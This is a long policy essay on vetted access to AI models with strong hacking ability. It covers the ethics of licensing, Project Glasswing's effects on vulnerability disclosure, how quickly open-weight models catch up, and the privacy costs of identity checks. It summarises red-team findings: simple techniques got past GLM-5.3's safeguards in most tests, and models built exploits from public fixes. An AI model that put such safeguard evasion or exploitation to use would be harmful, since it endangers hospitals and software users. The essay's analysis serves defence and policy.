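1. The activity can harm other people.
2. Doing it safely requires competence.
3. A moderately reliable test of that competence exists.
4. Society should therefore license the activity.

On this account, the first two conditions make a licence desirable in theory, and the third makes it something society ought to have. LaFollette acknowledges that tests are sometimes wrong. Some competent drivers fail because they freeze during the exam, and some bad ones pass by luck. A less reliable test will do if the activity could be extremely harmful and the restriction is minor, but the test must be extremely accurate if the harm is small and the restriction heavy. When a procedure is faulty enough, we should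 stop using it until we have a better one.

Advanced hacking tools clearly meet the first condition, but the second, that the activity requires competence, fits them only in part. Competence matters because an inexperienced tester could crash a hospital's systems by accident, but a thief may also be competent, and is more dangerous for it. Vetting programmes mostly try to screen out people with bad intentions, and intent is harder to test than skill. A learner driver can show an examiner that she can park, but no applicant can prove what they will want to do next month, and a dishonest applicant will imitate an honest one. Identity checks may still deter misuse, because people are easier to punish when the developer knows who they are. OpenAI tells applicants that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and combines them with other safeguards.

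Parenting raises a similar difficulty, since a violent temper isn't a lack of skill. LaFollette cites researchers in Nashville who used a short questionnaire to label 20% of interviewees as high risk. After a year, major breakdowns between parent and child were about four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. He took this as a hopeful sign for prediction. But if the low-risk group was the other 80%, it would still have produced between 44% and 50% of the breakdowns. A test that predicts behaviour much better than chance can also be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 2% of the low-risk group had a breakdown, for example, at least 90% of the high-risk group did not.

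LaFollette wanted to exclude only very bad parents, and said he would endorse a milder measure if it protected children just as well. A developer that followed his reasoning would refuse only applicants it had strong reason to suspect, and would monitor people instead of refusing them wherever monitoring worked.

### People who have done nothing wrong

An honest applicant who fails the checks is denied access without having broken any rule. The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but they want firm limits on coercion used before any harm occurs, partly because people can choose not to offend. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, argues that a law against creating risk should target a substantial risk and reduce it.

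These writers worry mainly about criminal punishment and detention, which are much harsher than losing access to a model. LaFollette replies to the same objection that someone denied a licence loses one opportunity but keeps every other liberty and can apply again. *Toleration, Social Justice*, which also defends parental licensing, notes that laws on drunk driving and food labelling interfere before anyone is hurt. The comparison with drunk driving doesn't help much, though, because the drunk driver, unlike the security officer, has already chosen to do something dangerous.

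A closer case is Nozick's example of a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can identify the harmless drivers in advance, but Nozick asks why they should bear the full burden of that uncertainty. He argues that society may forbid people with epilepsy to drive if those made safer by the ban compensate them for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. This principle of compensation doesn't cover someone who wants to play Russian roulette on a stranger, because stopping them doesn't put them at a disadvantage compared with normal life.

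Handfield argues in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that compensation for being barred from an activity should reflect what the activity is worth in general, not how much a particular person enjoyed it. A man who loves hunting down those who wrong him would get nothing for the lost thrill. By that standard, scanning a hospital's software for free and helping with repairs might compensate it for being refused access, but the same help wouldn't compensate a researcher who writes exploits for a living and can no longer compete.

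Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider case for a minimal state fails at every step. If so, one can still hold that people who become safer by burdening others should share that burden, but this view would need a separate basis, such as fairness.

### Judging people by their group

Developers often judge applicants by facts about groups, as when they prefer registered companies to people applying on their own. A lone researcher with an excellent record could object that she has a right to be treated as an individual.

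Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that every judgement about an individual rests on generalisations. A good reference counts in someone's favour only because people with good references tend to do well. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistical information. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that we must also give weight to how a person has shaped her own life and respect her ability to choose what she does next. On this view, the researcher's ten years of responsibly reporting flaws should count for more than her lack of an employer.

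Statistics can't determine which group a developer should use to judge an applicant's risk. Simons gives the example of a man whose estimated chance of dying in a car crash depends on whether he is classed as an American male, an actor born in Indiana or a regular smoker. Likewise, a researcher seeking access may be an individual applicant, a security professional and a person with a long public record, and each description may suggest a different risk. Gosepath rules out treating people as worth less because of their race, gender, ethnicity or religion. Of the remaining descriptions, the fairest seem to be those closest to what the applicant has done. Reviewing that evidence takes more staff time than checking a company register, so a developer with thousands of applicants will be tempted to rely on the register, even though it is a cruder signal.

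### Depending on a gatekeeper's goodwill

Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, and that its aim is to end oppression. This view, which philosophers call relational equality, is the basis of the complaint about equal standing, which a hospital could make even while it has access.

Axios described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Unlike a limit built into a model, which applies to everyone, a decision about users ranks them, so the gatekeeper's judgement matters more. Government control can make that judgement harder to challenge. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the question of who may use advanced models is moving from open politics into national security, and that the threshold for which models the US government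 previews is classified.

The best reply is that opening access to everyone wouldn't end the dependence, because the hospital and its patients would then depend on the goodwill of every person who could use the model against them. A gatekeeper can also limit its own discretion, as OpenAI promised to do through objective criteria. LaFollette would let applicants appeal and retake the test with different staff, to protect them from prejudiced officials. But a company that writes its own criteria can change them, and a second application to the same company isn't an independent appeal. Anderson's concern is therefore a better argument for outside control of the rules than for releasing the capability to everyone.

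### Denying the capability to everyone

Someone who objects to unequal access might prefer that nobody have the capability. Critics call this levelling down, because it makes some people worse off without helping anyone else. Gosepath accepts the criticism where equality is valued for its own sake, arguing that nothing can be good unless it is good for at least one person.

But a developer may withhold a model for safety, and then the charge of levelling down applies only if withholding protects nobody. In the invented scores above, the small hospital is at 50 when nobody has the capability and at 40 when everyone does, so withholding helps it compared with open release. Compared with vetted access that leads to shared repairs, withholding leaves both the hospital and the bank worse off, and the charge succeeds. A relational egalitarian might answer that the hospital still gains something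 because it no longer depends on a privileged group of defenders, though its patients could reasonably prefer the repairs.

### Agreement and disagreement

People who hold these different views could still agree to restrict a capability under the following conditions:

- Open release would add a serious risk for people who haven't accepted it.
- The checks separate dangerous users from honest ones well enough to justify what refusal costs.
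- The people at risk really do end up safer, and no milder measure would protect them as well.
- Anyone refused gets a reason and a real chance to show that the decision was wrong.

They would still disagree about what is owed to people who are refused access. Nozick would have the people who gain security compensate an honest applicant who is left at a disadvantage, while LaFollette asks only that the applicant can reapply easily. A follower of Rawls would go further and might require the developer or the government to pay for services that protect the worst off, whether or not they ever applied. If a company met all four conditions but was accountable to nobody outside it, LaFollette's argument would give little reason to object, but Anderson's would still count against it.

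## What a head start for selected defenders achieves and how long it lasts

Restricted access can make people safer even if they never get the capability, provided that those who do get it repair software that everyone uses. A hospital without access to a powerful hacking model still runs a web browser, an operating system and network equipment, and the companies that make these may have the model. Suppose the browser's maker uses it to find a flaw and releases an update that fixes it. If the hospital installs the update, a thief who gets an equally capable model six months later can't use that flaw to reach patients' records.

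To protect a hospital, the software's maker must find the flaw before an attacker does, engineers must write and test the repair, and the hospital must install it before thieves have a comparable model. Software whose makers don't take part remains unchanged. A small supplier's records program, used by perhaps forty hospitals, might get no attention.

### How Anthropic chose the first defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. By then, many partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. To support the work, Anthropic set aside up to $100 million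 in credits for its models and promised $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic chose the members. All twelve launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most make software or equipment that many other organisations depend on. Including such suppliers suits the project's purpose, because fixing a flaw in a popular browser protects far more people than fixing one in a hospital's own website.

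On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet security requirements before they got the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people who depend on an organisation's code is a better reason for choosing it than its size or a personal contact. But this criterion leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimated, in the same announcement, would probably need the most advanced tools.

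### What the selected firms did with their access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures the effect of early access using public records of software flaws. A disclosed flaw normally gets a standard identifier and a record of when it became public, whose product it affects and often who found it. Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, matched them to firms, and checked them against catalogues of flaws that attackers have used.

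The main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it. On one side are 13 Glasswing firms, meaning the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. On the other are 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models for the whole period. Other companies might have got the model in June, so they make a poorer comparison over the full year. Mosk estimated the equation

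log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more products than a router maker. The month effect removes anything that changed for all of them at once. What remains, β, is the extra growth that came with access.

The estimate for β was 0.784, which means disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level they would otherwise have reached. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month, so this amounts to roughly 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The best sign that the model caused the increase is that the number of flaws the firms reported finding themselves rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

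Mosk checked the result by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, which produced no effect, and by leaving out each Glasswing firm in turn, which still left a large one. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, changed nothing, but only nine of them had usable records. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave a much smaller increase of about 40%. That comparison has to stop in May, before the expansion, so it misses the steepest rise in disclosures. The 26 firms could also use strong American models that the Chinese firms couldn't, so some of the larger estimate may reflect the weaker tools available in China.

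Anthropic didn't pick its partners at random, and the Chinese firms differ from them in size and in the laws they follow. Chinese rules require firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what they may share abroad. Those rules would distort the comparison only if they had changed around April, and Mosk found no sign of that. Limiting the comparison to the 27 best-known Chinese firms lowered the estimated increase to about 90%.

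These results have a larger limitation as evidence for restricted access. Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that didn't, which is good evidence that access helps a defender. But nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, including the other firms and the thieves, so the study can't show how much anyone gained from everyone else being refused.

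### Outside researchers and attackers

Large software companies also rely on outside researchers, whom they pay for each valid report through "bug bounty" programmes. These researchers didn't have Mythos, and after April they were competing with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Compared with a researcher who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, one who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. The researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

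The 57% fall is small in absolute terms. It amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, and some of it may continue a decline that began earlier. The Glasswing firms didn't run short of outside help, since reports from newcomers quadrupled. The move benefited people who use other companies' software, because skilled researchers turned to code that the model hadn't reached. Mosk didn't measure how the researchers' earnings changed.

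Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change when Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks fell by two thirds. Suppose attackers exploit 14 out of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If disclosures rise to 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5% and the victims are no better off. Mosk calls this dilution and treats even the fall in the share as only suggestive.

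The study doesn't show that Glasswing reduced attacks, but it does suggest that attackers weren't yet using the additional flaws and that publishing them didn't lead to a surge in new attacks. Many security specialists had reason to fear such a surge, because each disclosure also informs attackers. If the repairs prevent attacks, the effect should show up later, because before the project began, attackers had probably already prepared most of the previously unknown flaws they used between April and September. The numbers make it very unlikely that attacks on these firms doubled, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

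### Getting repairs to the people at risk

Mosk could see when a company issued a repair but not whether anyone installed it. Glasswing firms fixed the flaws that one large reporting programme sent them about as quickly as before, and distributors of the Linux operating system still passed on half of the repairs within a day. These figures leave out the many flaws that nobody has disclosed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

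The delay was worst in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed a count of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 known repairs. Companies that own their code can repair flaws faster. Anthropic's business customers, using a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks.

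In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The number of repairs was low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The evidence is mostly against Schneier's claim about the model. Mosk cites a government-run test in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the best model from another American company scored 40.7, though that test measures skill at exploiting flaws, not at finding them. Schneier's complaint about the missing details is stronger, because outsiders can't check how serious a flaw was until it is public, and a company that counts its own discoveries has an interest in a high total.

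A repair can help attackers for a while. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each.

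The experiments cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, so a casual thief couldn't easily have copied them. They still show that a head start helps little if repairs reach users slowly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos earlier in the year, but an open-weight model still broke into Firefox that autumn. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they can send them out. For the hospital, the lesson is to install updates within hours where it can, although its staff may need longer to check that an update doesn't break a medical device.

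### Using the time

An adaptation buffer is the period before a dangerous capability spreads, which society can use to prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that restricting a model creates this buffer but does nothing to prepare society during it. The paper compares the restriction to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many old people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

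Ee and Kraprayoon object that the companies' programmes provide access to a model, which doesn't by itself protect anyone. Before a hospital can safely use a hacking model on its own network, someone has to turn the model into a tool that fits the hospital's equipment, test it where a failure won't hurt patients, and help the staff to run it. Security companies have little incentive to do this for hospitals, ports and water utilities, which are small and varied customers with little money, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for it. They want governments to follow the example of an American research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, in which one team is building a simulated hospital for tests. They would also send engineers to work inside the organisations that need help.

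Two criteria for deciding who should get help first are how many customers a defender serves and how much damage an attack on it would do. These criteria lead to different choices. A security company with thousands of clients can spread a new tool quickly, but an attack on a single water plant may do more damage.

The plan's weak point is its timetable. Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled staff could take years, and they estimate that open-weight models lag by about eight months. A government that began hiring and training on the day of a restricted release would still be doing so when open-weight models caught up. In the short term, then, most of the benefit has to come from suppliers that already serve many weak defenders, while slower work such as hiring and training has to begin before the next dangerous model exists.

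They also concede that a buffer delays a model's benefits and makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims about the model.

### How long the lead lasts

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in models that anyone can use. Evaluators estimate it by testing an open-weight model and finding the older closed model that did about as well on the same tests. The gap between the two release dates is their estimate.

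In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months before it. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model almost 7 months older. AISI is less confident in the longer figure because it has fewer of these simulations. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

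GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The two groups use different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown since July. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged only four months since January, so open-weight models seem to trail further in hacking than overall.

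Anthropic believes that models comparable to Mythos Preview have arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. By that account, Glasswing's lead over open-weight models lasted between four and five months. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first one took less than three. But counting back 6 to 7 months from August, as Barry's estimate suggests, gives January or February, before the launch of Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, since a model may do the same kind of thing as Mythos but less well. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of a rival's product,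 although the Firefox experiments support its main point.

The lag also varies from one open-weight model to the next. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. It later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with AISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell far short of the leading American models at exploiting flaws. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in early November, and early results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws.

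Meanwhile, closed models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, never did. A restriction on what Mythos Preview could do in April may therefore no longer be useful, while a restriction on the newest models is only starting to be. Any end date should apply to a particular level of capability rather than a whole programme.

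None of these figures shows how long a head start would last in biology, so a developer that used them to set an end date for a restriction there would be guessing. AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities. The nearest estimate is the gap of four to eight months in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which concerns models in general. According to the same report, models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, but it gives no estimate of how long open-weight models take to reach that level.

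### When a restriction stops paying

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the lag sets the useful life of a restriction. Suppose that restricting a model prevents 100 units of harm a month at first, and that this protection falls steadily to zero over eight months as other models catch up. After t months it is 100 × (1 − t/8). The restriction also costs 20 units a month in lost benefits, such as the flaws that the hospital's security officer would have found. It stops paying when the two are equal:

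100 × (1 − t/8) = 20, so t = 6.4 months.

By then the restriction has produced a net gain of 256 units. If the developer keeps it for the full eight months, the gain shrinks to 240. After that, the restriction prevents nothing and still reduces the gain by 20 units a month, so the gain reaches zero by month 20.

| Assumptions | Stops paying after | Net gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 8 months, initial protection of 100, cost of 20 a month | 6.4 months | 256 |
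| Lag of 4 months | 3.2 months | 128 |
| Cost of 50 a month | 4.0 months | 100 |
| Cost that starts at 20 and rises by 5 each month | 4.6 months | 183 |
| Initial protection of 1,000 | 7.8 months | 3,842 |

Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others. The most realistic change is probably the one that makes refusing an honest defender more harmful over time. A defender without the model loses little while thieves don't have one either, but loses more each month as thieves get better tools. Refusing the hospital is therefore likely to do more harm just as the protection fades.

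Making the harm ten times worse extends the restriction by less than a month and a half. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, refusing people access can't prevent the harm, however severe it is. A severe harm justifies a longer restriction only if it's uncertain whether others have caught up. Suppose that after eight months there is still a 5% chance that no equivalent model is freely available. If the restriction initially prevented 100 units of expected harm a month, another month would prevent 5 and impose a burden of 20, so the developer should lift it. If it initially prevented 1,000, another month would prevent 50, so the developer should wait.

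The case for waiting is stronger if the harm or the release is irreversible, because a developer can lift a restriction later but can't take back a published file or undo an epidemic. The same reasoning could keep a restriction in place for years, though, since any doubt above 2% is enough to justify it in the last example. A developer that relies on such doubts should have someone test the open-weight models to resolve them.

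Protection might stay high until a model like GLM-5.3 appears and then drop sharply, rather than fall steadily. In that case, the developer would do better to watch for such a model than to rely on a fixed number of months.

### Ending on a date or on a condition

A restriction with an expiry date ends on that date unless someone renews it, while one with an exit condition ends when a specified event occurs, such as a safeguard passing a test. Anyone can check a date, but it may arrive while the danger is still high or long after it has passed. An exit condition can follow the danger more closely, but somebody has to decide whether it has been met.

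Anthropic has preferred to set conditions for general release. In May it said it would release models as capable as Mythos to the public once it had far stronger safeguards. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar condition for releasing newer models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused general release "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that these safeguards fell below the standard that more capable models need.

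The pause in releases is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced at the same time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Customers therefore can't use the six weeks to predict when the withheld models will come out.

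The release pause has a sensible aim. If better classifiers can stop misuse, Anthropic can eventually serve the public without vetting everyone, and it has a commercial reason to get there quickly. But Amodei's stated condition for ending the pause doesn't specify how many attacks the classifiers must stop or how much honest work they may block. Anthropic both imposed the pause and judges when it should end. It could publish a target, because it already takes such measurements. Fasano and colleagues tried the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 on protected Claude models, and none worked. Those techniques were simple, so a target for stronger models would have to include harder ones. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access to its models similar to that of employees. These evaluators could confirm whether the classifiers had met the target.

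A condition about the developer's own safeguards also fails to account for what other models can do. If Anthropic's classifiers never become good enough, the condition would keep a model from honest defenders even after thieves could download an equivalent one. A better rule would end the restriction when the safeguards are good enough or when an equivalent model becomes freely available, whichever comes first. It could also set a review date, when the restriction would lapse unless the developer published evidence for keeping it. With a lag of four months, a review after six months would come too late, since the restriction in the example above stops being worthwhile after 3.2 months.

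### Whether adaptation should come first

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that non-proliferation, or trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, is the wrong approach to misuse and that society should concentrate on adapting. The short lags strongly support this view. Permanently keeping a capability from spreading would require control over every developer able to train such a model, in every country, and over what people run on their own computers. Those controls would burden far more people than a vetting programme does, and a single company could defeat them by publishing its model's parameters. Z.ai published its parameters within five months of the Glasswing launch. Faster updates and better backups, by contrast, protect a hospital whichever model an attacker uses.

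A supporter of Glasswing can accept nearly all of this and reply that adapting takes time, which a restriction provides. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly in April, browser makers would have started looking for flaws on the same day as attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon take this position when they say that managed access complements helping defenders but does not replace it. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that halting AI development is infeasible, but that the size of the risk depends on the safeguards developers choose and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

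The main disagreement is over how much to spend on lengthening the lag. In the invented example, doubling the lag from four months to eight doubles the net gain from 128 units to 256. If the controls required cost more than the additional 128 units, the money would do more good spent on the hospitals.

Some people doubt that the head start was worth much. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Then came "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert still largely holds this view but admits to being nervous about it, and notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. The quiet month is weaker evidence than it looks, because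 by August the selected defenders had been making repairs for more than four months and may have caused some of the calm. A leak in April would have come before those repairs.

Giving defenders a few months to adapt provides less protection in biology than in software. A browser maker can send a repair to hundreds of millions of computers in a week, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and deaths can't be reversed. The case for withholding a biological capability altogether is therefore stronger, as long as nobody else has released it.

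## Privacy and anonymity under identity checks

A developer has to know who defenders are if it wants to give some of them a head start. OpenAI and Anthropic both hand most of that work to Persona, a San Francisco company that verifies identities for other businesses. An applicant such as the hospital's security officer shows her passport to Persona and sends her questions to the developer, so her privacy depends on what data each company keeps.

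### The check, step by step

The officer starts by photographing her passport, driving licence or identity card. Anthropic rejects scans, screenshots and digital licences, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the same exclusions. Software reads her name and date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. She then takes a selfie, and Persona compares the geometry of her face with the document's photograph to test whether the document belongs to her. A liveness test checks that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture or recording. Persona performs the document and liveness checks for Anthropic, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*.

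Persona may also look the applicant up in outside databases. Under its *Processor Privacy Policy*, these include national ID registries, credit bureaus, phone and utility company records, and lists of postal addresses. Persona doesn't tell the organizations it queries why it is asking. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI's vetting also considers the health of the applicant's device.

Anthropic leaves the ID images and selfies on Persona's systems, where its own staff can view them, for example to review an appeal. Persona destroys its face scans when the check ends or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps its applicants' data, but CyberInsider found no retention period for documents, selfies or face scans in the privacy policy that took effect in July. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction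 in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the ID or selfie used for an age check within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an estimated age. OpenAI makes no similar promise on its identity verification page.

In February, researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's code on the open internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the files described 269 checks, including searches for unfavourable news coverage and comparisons of faces with watchlists. Persona replied that the exposed site held no customer data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. The leak did reveal the range of checks Persona's software can run, which few applicants could have known before.

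### Why developers keep the questions too

Some business customers had zero data retention with Anthropic until June, when the company began keeping conversations with its strongest models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A classifier can't detect this pattern without a record of the earlier prompts.

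Anthropic requires retention in its vetting programme for the same reason. Stored conversations can also reveal a stolen password, because someone can notice a change in behaviour even though the thief's requests appear to come from the hospital.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated monitor flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a monitor has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

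These limits may not be enough for people with confidential work. A firm that tests its clients' defences has promised to keep the flaws it finds secret, and a hospital owes its patients confidentiality too. Neither the clients nor the patients agreed to let an AI company hold a copy of their information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers must follow rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Some must also notify their own customers whenever another company starts to hold those customers' data.

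Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic relaxed its retention requirement after businesses complained. Its planned replacement would let a customer store the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems would search them and send any alerts to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, organisations with an exemption for the strongest models can use the vetting programme without retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default in November. Individuals apply through consumer plans, on which Anthropic already kept conversations, so a lone researcher gets less privacy than a large bank.

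OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, also searches across related requests while the customer keeps control of the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI says vetted organisations that want zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber must set up this system. Anthropic's design alerts the customer instead, which works well when a thief has stolen a password but badly when the customer's own managers are the culprits. OpenAI can act against such a customer, but can't read the evidence unless the customer shares it.

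### Stolen, linked and subpoenaed records

On 1 September, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The scans were traced to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for businesses such as car-rental firms and cannabis shops. In *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, Whittaker (2026) reported that the company later put the number of people affected at 13 to 15 million and said the hackers had access for at least five months. IDScan hadn't seen all the stolen data, and repeated scans of the same licence may explain part of the gap.

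Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names IDScan as a contractor, but Persona handles the same kinds of documents for them. Deleting those documents quickly would limit the damage from a breach, but hackers could still copy new ones as they arrived. Suppose a contractor checks 1,000 people a day. If it keeps their documents for seven days, it holds 7,000 people's records at any time, and if it keeps them for three years, it holds about 1.1 million. Hackers who stayed for 154 days, as at IDScan, would get about 161,000 people's records in the first case and 1.25 million in the second.

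A developer may also need to keep users' identity documents for longer to give them a fair chance to contest a refusal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach involving a customer-service contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

Someone who steals a licence linked to a record of questions learns what its owner is working on as well as who they are. The officer's questions could describe flaws that the hospital hasn't repaired yet, and a journalist's could point to a confidential source. Keeping the ID images at Persona and the conversations elsewhere makes it harder to steal both, but gives less protection against an authority that can demand records from both companies.

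Persona's policy allows it to disclose face scans in response to a warrant or subpoena, and Anthropic says it may share verification data when a valid legal process requires it. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that it would have deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until September and didn't apply to business customers with zero data retention. A company that promises to delete data may therefore be ordered to keep it, a risk it avoids by never storing the data. If the customer holds the records, an investigator can still demand them, but the customer has a better chance to object.

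### Asking less when someone is watching

The best evidence that surveillance changes what people look up comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the news. People searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

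*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reports a similar change in visits to Wikipedia. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth, and the long-term trend also turned downwards. Reading such articles is legal and usually harmless, so most of the lost reading was probably innocent.

Neither study followed individuals, and changes in the news could explain part of the decline. Both studies also concern people who had just discovered that a government might be watching. Someone who applies for vetted access knows about the monitoring and has accepted it, so the drop of a fifth may not apply to them. Still, most questions about breaking into computers sound alarming, and an honest tester may avoid one that a reviewer could misread. The largest effect may be on people who never apply, who don't appear in a developer's usage records.

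### Working under another name

Some security researchers don't publish under their legal names. Celeste, one of those who found Persona's exposed code, goes by the handle vmfunc, according to The Rage. A researcher who embarrasses a company may receive legal threats, and one who investigates criminals may become their target. The seller of the stolen licences advertised the service by offering the licence of Brian Krebs, the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity, as a free sample.

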